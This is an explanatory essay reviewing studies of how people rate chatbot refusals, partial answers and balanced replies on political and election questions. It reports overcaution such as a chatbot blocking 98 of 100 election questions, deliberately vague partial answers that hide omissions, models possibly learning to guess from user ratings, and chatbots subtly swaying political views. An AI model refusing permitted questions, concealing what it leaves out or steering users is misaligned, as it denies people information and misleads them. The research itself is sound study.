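Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared correct answers, false answers and refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. In February 2026, 599 Americans each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and geography, with a reply to each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance, and the researchers had them make half of the answers false. Participants in one of the five groups saw no refusals, those in two groups saw two each, and those in the other two groups saw four each. In one of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups, the refusals included a reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

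In all four groups that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Satisfaction fell roughly twice as much from false answers to refusals as it did from correct answers to false ones.

Participants rated false answers 0.82 points less accurate than correct ones on a five-point scale, but the false answers still averaged about 3.1. Many participants probably half believed them, so the accuracy ratings don't show that people knowingly prefer a falsehood to no answer. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to be unhappy with it, and a voter who gets a false registration deadline may be satisfied until they try to register too late. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a refusal protected anyone. Nahar and colleagues also warn that models trained on such ratings may learn to guess when they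 are unsure.

Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. The table shows satisfaction with the refusals themselves, from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement in the second row was small enough to be due to chance. Someone who asks several election questions of a chatbot with an election filter will be refused nearly every time. In 2024, Gemini blocked 98 of AI Forensics' 100 election questions, a far higher rate than the four in 18 that counted as frequent here, so a better explanation might not have made its refusals much more popular.

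Nahar and colleagues found no sign that users trust a chatbot's other answers more when it admits that it can't answer some questions. Participants rated a chatbot that sometimes refused as no more confident than one that never did, and its answers as no more accurate. Extra trust would have been unwarranted, because half of the chatbot's answers were false in every group. A chatbot that refused mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust over time, but this experiment couldn't test that.

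The refusals did little to lower the chatbot's overall ratings. At the end, all five groups gave it about the same average scores for how likeable, competent, trustworthy and useful it was. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so the users who most dislike refusals may be among those who most need protection from errors.

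Nahar and colleagues deliberately left out questions about politics, religion and other polarizing subjects. Participants had no reason to wonder which side a refusal favoured, so a company whose chatbot refuses questions about candidates can't take reassurance from the steady overall ratings.

### Which refusals do people mind least?

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues compared full answers with four ways of withholding one: a flat refusal with no reason, an explained refusal, a redirection to information on a safer, related topic, and a partial answer. The partial answer sounded cooperative but was deliberately vague, and it didn't mention that it left anything out.

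The 480 participants each rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840. They chose the topics but imagined a motive they were assigned, which was harmless for half of the questions and harmful for the rest. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either to put in a coffee-table book or to find some that could offend a particular group. The average ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, come from the study's regression results.

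| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

Flat refusals did worst on every measure. Compared with full answers, they lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and raised frustration by 2.85 points. Partial answers had less than half that effect, lowering satisfaction by 1.41 points and raising frustration by 1.11 points.

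The transparency ratings are a reason for companies to be cautious about copying this approach. Participants rated the partial answers slightly more transparent than refusals that came with an explanation, presumably because they couldn't see what was missing. Suppose a user asks who won the 2020 election and a chatbot makes a few remarks about how the Electoral College works. It might annoy fewer people than a chatbot that says it can't discuss elections, but it would be less honest about what it was doing. Fisher and colleagues would call such a reply avoidance. If the vagueness were meant to steer users, it would also violate OpenAI's rule against concealing relevant facts.

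Whether a reply matched participants' expectations explained far more of their ratings than the assigned motive did. This suggests a refusal will bother users less if they already know the chatbot never discusses elections, and more if it answered the same question last week. The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect implies, because participants rated the match and their satisfaction at the same time. Someone annoyed by a reply may also report that it wasn't what they expected.

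None of the 20 questions was about an election, a party or a candidate. The closest was about how inflation affects everyday life, and its harmful version involved writing a misleading speech for a political group. Another was about how vaccines work, a factual question on a politically charged subject. Zheng and colleagues also didn't ask whether a reply favoured a political side.

An earlier study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion about flat refusals. It tested four styles of refusal in two experiments, one about things a model can't do and one about things its developer doesn't allow. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and rated them less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

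The two studies disagree somewhat about the value of redirecting users. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, redirections did slightly better than explained refusals on helpfulness, frustration and how disturbed participants felt, but worse on satisfaction, transparency, ethical appropriateness and willingness to use the chatbot again. Neither result is much evidence about how users would judge a chatbot that sends voters to an election office. Users may well judge a link to the right official page more kindly than a redirection to a safer topic, because the link leads to an answer to their original question.

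### Refusals in real use

Participants in these experiments rated replies to other people's questions. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, people type their own questions, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyses nearly 50,000 of these votes and separates ethical refusals, in which a model declines on moral grounds, from technical refusals, in which it lacks the ability or information to answer.

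In Pasch's study, ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time, technical refusals 16 percent and ethical refusals 8 percent, with many votes ending in ties. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4 percent of the time. Some of the difference between the two kinds of refusal may come from the questions, since people may accept a model's failure to give today's gold price more readily than its refusal to tell a certain joke. Pasch adjusted for the models and for the length and wording of the replies, but not fully for what people had asked.

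By this classification, Gemini's "still learning" message sounds like a technical refusal, while a message stating a general rule against discussing politics sounds more like an ethical one. If users judge political refusals as they judge others, they would mind the technical message less. But knowing about a general rule should make them less suspicious, so the message they mind least may not be the one that seems most neutral.

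Users were a little more forgiving when the request was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11 percent of the time if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the question, and 7 percent if it hadn't. A question about registering to vote would presumably belong to the second group. Longer refusals and those that referred to what the user had asked also did better. Pasch did not analyse political questions separately.

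A vote shows which of two replies someone prefers, but most people see only one reply and then decide whether to go on. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how refusals affect that decision in logs of real conversations. The method relies on the randomness in models' replies. The same model will sometimes refuse a question and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, so comparing what users do next gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. In symbols, the effect is

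$$\tau = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,].$$

$T = 1$ means that the model refused. $Y(1)$ is 1 if the user writes another message after the refusal and 0 if they don't, and $Y(0)$ is 1 if they would have written another message after an answer and 0 if they wouldn't have. Nobody can observe $Y(0)$ for a user whom the model refused, so Kireyev estimates it from similar questions that the model answered.

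Thirteen samples, each covering one model in one set of logs, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The largest reduction was for the original GPT-4, from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo users seemed to write more after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to persistent people retrying the same request, so further messages don't necessarily mean that a user is satisfied.

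These figures come from questions that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, which probably excludes most ordinary questions about elections. The argument about protecting voters also depends on the share of people who look elsewhere after a refusal, which these figures don't measure. Some users stopped writing, but the logs don't show whether they went to an official website or gave up.

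### What does it cost to look biased?

If refusing makes a chatbot look partisan, users may be less persuaded when it later tries to correct their beliefs. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters say. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful.

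Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. Another group read only that AI models can be biased, without being told in which direction, and a control group read nothing.

| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
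|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.20 | – |
| Light warning of bias against their party | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval: 9–35%) |
| Strong warning of bias against their party | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval: 16–40%) |

The strong warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief entirely from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. People who read it stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing more. They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots. The effect on persuasion did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

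Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the message about bias in no particular direction. This suggests that a company should worry more about users suspecting its chatbot of favouring the other side than about users thinking it imperfect. A refusal would probably reduce persuasion by less than 28 percent, because the warning told people outright that the chatbot was biased against their party, while someone who gets a refusal has to infer that, and many won't. Even after the strong warning, ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect.

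Some users may also like a chatbot that leans their way. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot for checking facts, 88.8 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. A refusal that seems to favour one party could therefore drive some users away and please others, and an average over all users would not show this difference.

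### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured which side people thought a refusal favoured after a chatbot declined to answer their political questions. Published experiments that do this and compare the judgments of Democrats and Republicans are hard to find.

Existing studies cover parts of this question. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which people in both parties saw a left-leaning slant. That study measured perceived bias in what chatbots say about contentious topics, but not in their refusals. Silver and Shaw measured whether people suspect a hidden opinion, but only in human speakers. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, had 331 people in Germany use an election chatbot before the 2024 European Parliament vote. Many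 gave its failure to disclose its sources as a reason not to trust it. But the researchers didn't vary whether the chatbot answered, so they couldn't compare answers with refusals.

A suitable experiment could recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and have each of them ask a chatbot one question, either how to register to vote or whether abortion should be legal. The chatbot would respond in one of four ways, chosen at random:

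- a flat refusal
- a refusal that states a general rule, such as "I don't discuss elections or political issues with anyone"
- a redirect to an official or reference source
- an answer, which for abortion would set out both sides' arguments

People have opinions about AI companies before they use a chatbot, so a ninth group would rate the chatbot without asking it anything. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

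Participants would then rate the perceived slant from −3 (strongly favours Democrats) to +3 (strongly favours Republicans). Let $\bar{S}_D$ be the average rating among Democrats and $\bar{S}_R$ the average among Republicans. Two numbers summarise the result:

$$\text{shared slant} = \frac{\bar{S}_D + \bar{S}_R}{2}, \qquad \text{mutual suspicion} = \frac{\bar{S}_D - \bar{S}_R}{2}.$$

Suppose Democrats rate a refusal +0.8 (favoring Republicans) and Republicans rate it −0.8 (favoring Democrats). The shared slant is zero, so the refusal would look neutral if only the overall average were reported. But mutual suspicion is 0.8, because each party thinks the chatbot is on the other's side.

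The main explanations of how people see refusals predict different results for the abortion question.

| Explanation | Democrats think the refusal favours | Republicans think it favours | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing looks neutral | Neither party | Neither party | Trust is at least as high as after an answer |
| Refusing suggests concealed opposition | Republicans | Democrats | Suspicion grows if users state their party first |
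| The company's reputation decides | Democrats, if they think AI leans left | Democrats | Ratings are the same as in the group that asked nothing |
| Refusing looks like a failure | Neither party | Neither party | Ratings of competence fall |

The question about how to register to vote serves as a check. There is no opinion to hide about how to register, so if people distrust a refusal because they think the chatbot is hiding its opposition to their views, they should show little suspicion here. If both sides were just as suspicious of this refusal as of a refusal to discuss abortion, they would have to have some other reason, such as a belief that the company wants to keep their side from voting.

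The experiment would have to be fairly large. If ratings within each party have a standard deviation $\sigma$, and a refusal changes the difference between the parties' averages by $d$ compared with the group that asked nothing, the number of people needed from each party in each group is about

$$n = \frac{4\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

to detect the change four times in five. With $\sigma = 1.5$ and $d = 0.5$, that is about 280, or roughly 5,000 people across all nine groups. A change of half a point is a quarter of the difference that Silver and Shaw found between liberal and conservative audiences in their first experiment, so this design could detect a much weaker effect than theirs.

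A follow-up could test selective refusals by showing each participant a chatbot's replies to two questions, one about a candidate from each party. Some participants would see it refuse both questions, and others would see it refuse only one. If people recognise an even-handed rule, refusing both should produce much less mutual suspicion than refusing one. The test would also separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the political moment, which was not possible with the episodes of June 2024 and October 2026.

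AI companies could run such tests on their own users. Kireyev points out that experiments on refusals raise an ethical problem because the company has to answer some users' risky requests that it would normally refuse. That objection is much weaker for questions about how to register to vote, which the best-known chatbots already answer.

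## Does a balanced answer look more neutral than a refusal?

A balanced answer probably looks more neutral than a refusal on contested questions. Two large American studies of how people judge political replies found that people who disagree strongly about an issue still tend to like answers that don't favour a side, though neither study compared balanced answers directly with refusals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also check for refusals when they test their models for political bias. Balance is much riskier on factual questions, where it can make a false claim look respectable.

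### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral reply as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on both sides of an issue, and about equal approval from each. They base this on the idea, taken from conflict mediation, that neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust.

Suppose each reply $y$ to a question $x$ gets an approval score between 0 and 1 from each side, $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$. The first step is to discard any reply that another reply beats, meaning that one side likes the other reply more and the opposing side likes it at least as much. The replies that are left form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$. Neither side could get a reply it likes more than one of these without the other side getting one it likes less. The second step is to choose the reply on the frontier with the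 smallest gap between the two scores:

$$y_x^{*} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|.$$

Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval. The invented scores below show why a refusal could fail the test.

| Reply | Liberals' approval | Conservatives' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the liberal side | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 | Yes |
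| Argues the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Balanced answer | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |

Both sides prefer the balanced answer to the refusal, so the first step eliminates the refusal and the balanced answer wins. Judged by the gap alone, the refusal would be the most neutral reply, because it has no gap. In this example, both sides even prefer an argument for the opposing view to no answer. The refusal could reach the frontier only if every other reply scored below 0.30 with at least one side.

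This result depends on treating approval as part of neutrality. Someone who thinks neutrality only means not favouring a side could reasonably call the refusal fully neutral but unpopular. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that refusing may be a valid form of neutrality, but they want an information source that people on all sides will use and trust.

### What both sides approved of

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 20 contested American issues, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they collected ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered all 200 questions in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three replies to each question: one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. This produced 1,600 replies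 of up to about 150 words each.

The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one reply on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair." The table shows average approval, how often each kind of reply reached the frontier, and how often it was the point of maximum equal approval among the eight replies tested.

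| Reply | Liberal side | Conservative side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer by GPT | 0.69 | 0.68 | 85% of issues | 60% of issues |
| Claude's usual answer | 0.70 | 0.64 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini's usual answer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT's usual answer | 0.72 | 0.60 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama's usual answer | 0.70 | 0.59 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok's usual answer | 0.61 | 0.60 | 5% | 0% |

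Approval of the balanced answers differed between the two sides by less than 5 percent on average. A reply that argued for the reader's own side scored about 0.75, and switching to a balanced answer lowered that score by less than 10 percent. Grok's average gap was just as small, but on nearly every issue some other reply scored at least as high with both sides and higher with one. Grok also had larger gaps on individual issues that offset each other in the average, because it leaned liberal on some, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation.

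Balance reduced approval much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion and liberals' by 14 percent on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to the other side appearing at all. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

However, agreement that the reply was fair fell by at most 2 percent on average. This is probably the study's best evidence on whether balanced answers look neutral, because it suggests that many people who would rather read their own side's case still consider a balanced answer fair.

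None of the eight kinds of reply was a refusal, so the study doesn't show how a refusal would have scored. But every issue had at least one reply that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so a refusal could reach the frontier only by scoring above 0.60 with at least one of them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on non-political questions, people's satisfaction with refusals that gave a reason was equivalent to about 0.31 on the same scale. Satisfaction isn't the same as approval, and people may be more forgiving of refusals about politics, but a refusal would need roughly double that score with at least one side to reach the frontier.

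A single approval score might also be unfair to refusals. Stray and colleagues could treat approval as a stand-in for fairness and trust because participants' answers to the seven statements were correlated. That correlation might be weaker for refusals, since a reader could agree that a refusal isn't biased against their view and also that it doesn't include their view. The statement about bias already had the weakest correlation with the others, though the researchers attributed this to its negative wording.

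The balanced answers had some advantages over what a chatbot normally writes. GPT-5.4 wrote a full argument for each side, then shortened both to the same length, and the order of the sides varied between questions. A chatbot that writes a balanced answer without these steps may do worse. The participants were also judging replies to other people's questions. Usual answers got lower ratings when the question was partisan, and someone who has just typed an angry question may be harder to please than a paid participant reading one.

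### How slanted do ordinary answers look?

In early 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics, including whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. They showed pairs of replies to 10,007 Americans, without naming the models, and asked which way each reply leaned. This produced 180,126 ratings, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

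On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's reply as left-leaning. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw a weaker one in seven companies' models. So the result doesn't just reflect Republicans' distrust of technology companies. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that in Google's. Shibu (2025) reports in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* that people saw no slant in Gemini 2.5's replies on 21 topics, a left-leaning one on six and a right-leaning one on three.

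The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, and the replies then used more words such as "complex" and "balance". People, especially Republicans, saw less slant in these replies. People also considered them higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. With this instruction, a Google model answered the death penalty question by acknowledging uncertainty and giving strong arguments for both sides.

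In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round from late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to replies that people had judged unslanted than to those that leaned either way. Republicans did rate right-leaning replies higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated left-leaning ones higher than Republicans did. The overall preference for unslanted replies seems to conflict with Stray and colleagues' finding that people approve most of a reply that argues for their side. But Hall's participants read what models normally say, while Stray and colleagues had GPT argue one side on purpose. A deliberate argument may please supporters more than an accidental slant.

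Neither Harrison's account nor Hall's essay mentions a rating for refusals. The ratings for the neutrality instruction therefore show that a cautious answer looks less slanted than an ordinary one, but not how either compares with a refusal. In March 2025, Google's Gemini app was still refusing questions about elections and political figures, while people in this study rated Google's models the least slanted when the models discussed policy. Google may have had less reason than its competitors to fear that its answers would look partisan.

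### How companies score refusals

In OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias, another model grades ChatGPT's replies from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Five faults count as bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a question with several legitimate views, and refusing without a valid justification under the Model Spec. A balanced answer is therefore the safest way to get a good score on a contested question.

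OpenAI found that such refusals were rare. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models, but most of the bias took other forms, such as personal opinions and one-sided coverage, so we can infer little about refusals from this improvement. The test also leaves out replies that use web search, which ChatGPT relies on for much of its current election information.

Anthropic tests models with pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. A model might have to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens health care, and then argue that the law weakens it. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes three scores from the test. One, even-handedness, measures whether the two replies are equally detailed and engaged, and the others measure acknowledgment of counterarguments and refusals. The refusal score is necessary because a model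 that refused both requests would have treated them equally.

Fortune (2025) lists the even-handedness scores from November 2025: 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differences of a point or two between companies mean little, because Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that Claude and GPT-5, used as graders, sometimes disagreed about whether a pair of replies was even-handed.

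When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it published figures but not a detailed test. It said the model refused fewer than 2 percent of debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Meta also reported unequal refusals on less than 1 percent of debated topics, as interest.co.nz noted. Yet Llama 4 had by far the lowest even-handedness score in Anthropic's test seven months later. The two companies used different questions, but their results show that a model can refuse both sides at similarly low rates and still answer one of them better.

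| Company | What counts against a model | Who grades | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A political refusal without a valid justification, as one of five kinds of bias | GPT-5 | Refusals rare |
| Anthropic | Refusing either request in a pair, scored separately from even-handedness | Claude, with GPT-5 as a check | Low refusal rates for Claude |
| Meta | Refusing debated topics, and refusing one side more often | Not stated in its release figures | Below 2% refused, below 1% unequal |

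A company's own test is good at showing whether a new model does better than the last one on the same questions. It is also cheap enough to run before every release, whereas Hall says that large surveys cost too much to repeat regularly. But the company decides what bias means. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of bias or agreed way to measure it. OpenAI's rule about refusals is somewhat circular, because OpenAI also writes the document that determines which justifications for refusing are valid.

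Brookings objects that outsiders can't tell how OpenAI and Anthropic developed their tests, whether companies can game them, or whether they measure the same thing. Stray and colleagues also call the company tests proprietary and opaque. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which has published its method and questions so that others can repeat the test. But a competitor could use the published questions to train a model to do well on that particular test.

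Hall objects that models are poor judges of how people see political replies. In his research, their grades often differed from Americans' judgments. Using several models as judges doesn't fully solve this. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) borrowed ideas from OpenAI's test and had three models score replies from far left to far right. The models ranked the replies' overall leanings very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.91, but agreed less about how far replies shifted when users revealed their identity and opinions (0.38 to 0.76). Even if the models agreed perfectly, people might still judge the replies differently.

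Grok got one of the best scores in Anthropic's test, yet Americans in Hall's second round rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results can be right, because a model may write equally good essays for and against a policy when users ask for them, but favour one side when someone asks what the country should do.

### The case against balance

The most serious objection to balanced answers is that they can mislead people about facts. The LGBTQ rights organisation GLAAD complained that Llama 4 had begun mentioning conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, in some of its replies. A spokesperson quoted by AI Magazine (2025) said that this "both-sidesism" legitimises harmful falsehoods. Hall gives a more absurd example from February 2024. A user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more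 harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide.

The usual reply is that chatbots should give balanced answers only to questions about values. Stray and colleagues, for instance, asked about support for carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. They also expect equal approval to discourage falsehoods, because people will mark down a misleading argument from the other side. This is plausible when the other side can recognise the falsehood, but it works less well when one side firmly believes it. If a chatbot says plainly that Biden won in 2020, many people who think the election was stolen will disapprove, so a vaguer reply could come closer to equal approval. Stray and colleagues leave the effect on accuracy to future research.

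Many political questions also mix facts with values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs it would eliminate, which economists can study, and partly on how one weighs those jobs against higher pay. A good answer would report the evidence on jobs, including any disagreement among economists, and give both sides only on the trade-off. The risk of false balance is a poor argument for refusing, because someone who asks whether conversion therapy works needs to hear that it doesn't, and a refusal fails to tell them.

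A second objection is that whoever writes a balanced answer can slant it by giving one side weaker arguments or leaving out a third position. Giving both sides the same number of words doesn't prevent this. Stray and colleagues rely on each side to notice when a chatbot has argued that side's case badly, and both sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally. Participants strongly disliked 4 percent of balanced answers, compared with 14 percent of one-sided ones. But 45 percent of the comments on the strongly disliked balanced answers called them one-sided. Some of these complaints may reflect the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

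Deciding which views deserve a place in the answer is harder. The study had two sides per issue, so its abortion question grouped people who would allow abortion in most cases with those who would allow it in all. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing positions by how many people hold them. In a population of $n$ people, an answer with $k$ positions would represent any group of at least $n/k$ people with similar views, so an answer with four positions would represent any such group that made up at least a quarter of the population. This rule limits a developer's discretion, but it wouldn't guarantee a place for a view held by 5 percent of people unless the answer covered 20 positions, and it would also include a falsehood if enough people believed it.

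Refusing avoids this choice for any single question, but the developer still has to choose which questions are too political to answer. Users can't inspect the reasoning behind a refusal the way they can inspect a balanced answer and complain that it left something out.

The third objection, that answering gives a chatbot a chance to persuade people, favours refusing the most. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which. In one task, they divided a city's remaining budget between four services, discussed their split with the chatbot and then divided the budget again. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share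 for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

The neutral version may have influenced people too. It declined to take a stance on 76 percent of the statements in a political quiz, yet after people in both parties used it to learn about little-known policies that liberals tend to support, they favoured those policies more. Its answers may have been slanted, or people may have liked the policies once they understood them. The experiment can't show which, because it had no group that learned about the policies without a chatbot. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, an old model, and people may be harder to persuade on familiar issues such as abortion.

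Stray and colleagues reply that a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the most persuasive facts. If one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade. That is a good defence of informing people, but it doesn't cover influence from emphasis or tone, which users may not notice. Because a popular chatbot talks to so many people, even a small unintended influence could matter in a close election. A refusal removes that risk from the conversation, though the user may then go to a more partisan source.

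Another objection to balanced answers is that neutrality helps the stronger side. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. The first reply is only partly convincing, because a small group can be powerful, as the wealthy are in a debate about taxing them. But refusing doesn't help the weaker side either, and it withholds arguments that side might want others to hear.

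### Where refusing is still defensible

Refusing makes the most sense when the user wants something no balanced answer could provide. A chatbot can't recommend two opposing candidates equally, but it can decline to pick one and still compare them, so the user loses only the recommendation. The same approach works when someone asks for the chatbot's own opinion on abortion. OpenAI's test would penalise the chatbot for giving one, but a balanced answer without one shouldn't count as a refusal.

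Balance isn't a sensible goal when a request is to deceive voters. A chatbot that wrote false polling information for both parties would be even-handed, but it would do more harm than one that wrote it for only one party. In Anthropic's multi-message simulations of covert campaigns to manipulate opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94 percent. Stray and colleagues also accept that a chatbot shouldn't represent some positions, such as those that incite imminent violence.

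Whether a refusal looks neutral also depends on the chatbot's purpose. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals are an important part of making a model that many people can use. Few customers would suspect a bank's chatbot of political bias if it declined to discuss immigration, because they would not expect it to discuss politics. The same refusal is harder to justify from a general assistant that people use instead of a search engine.

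A company may also have good reason to decline to answer when it can't yet check its answers for balance. Stray and colleagues tested balance only with Americans, on American issues, and disputes in another country may have different sides. If a company hasn't asked people there whether its answers represent them fairly, redirecting users to several local sources could be safer than giving an answer that looks balanced only to outsiders.
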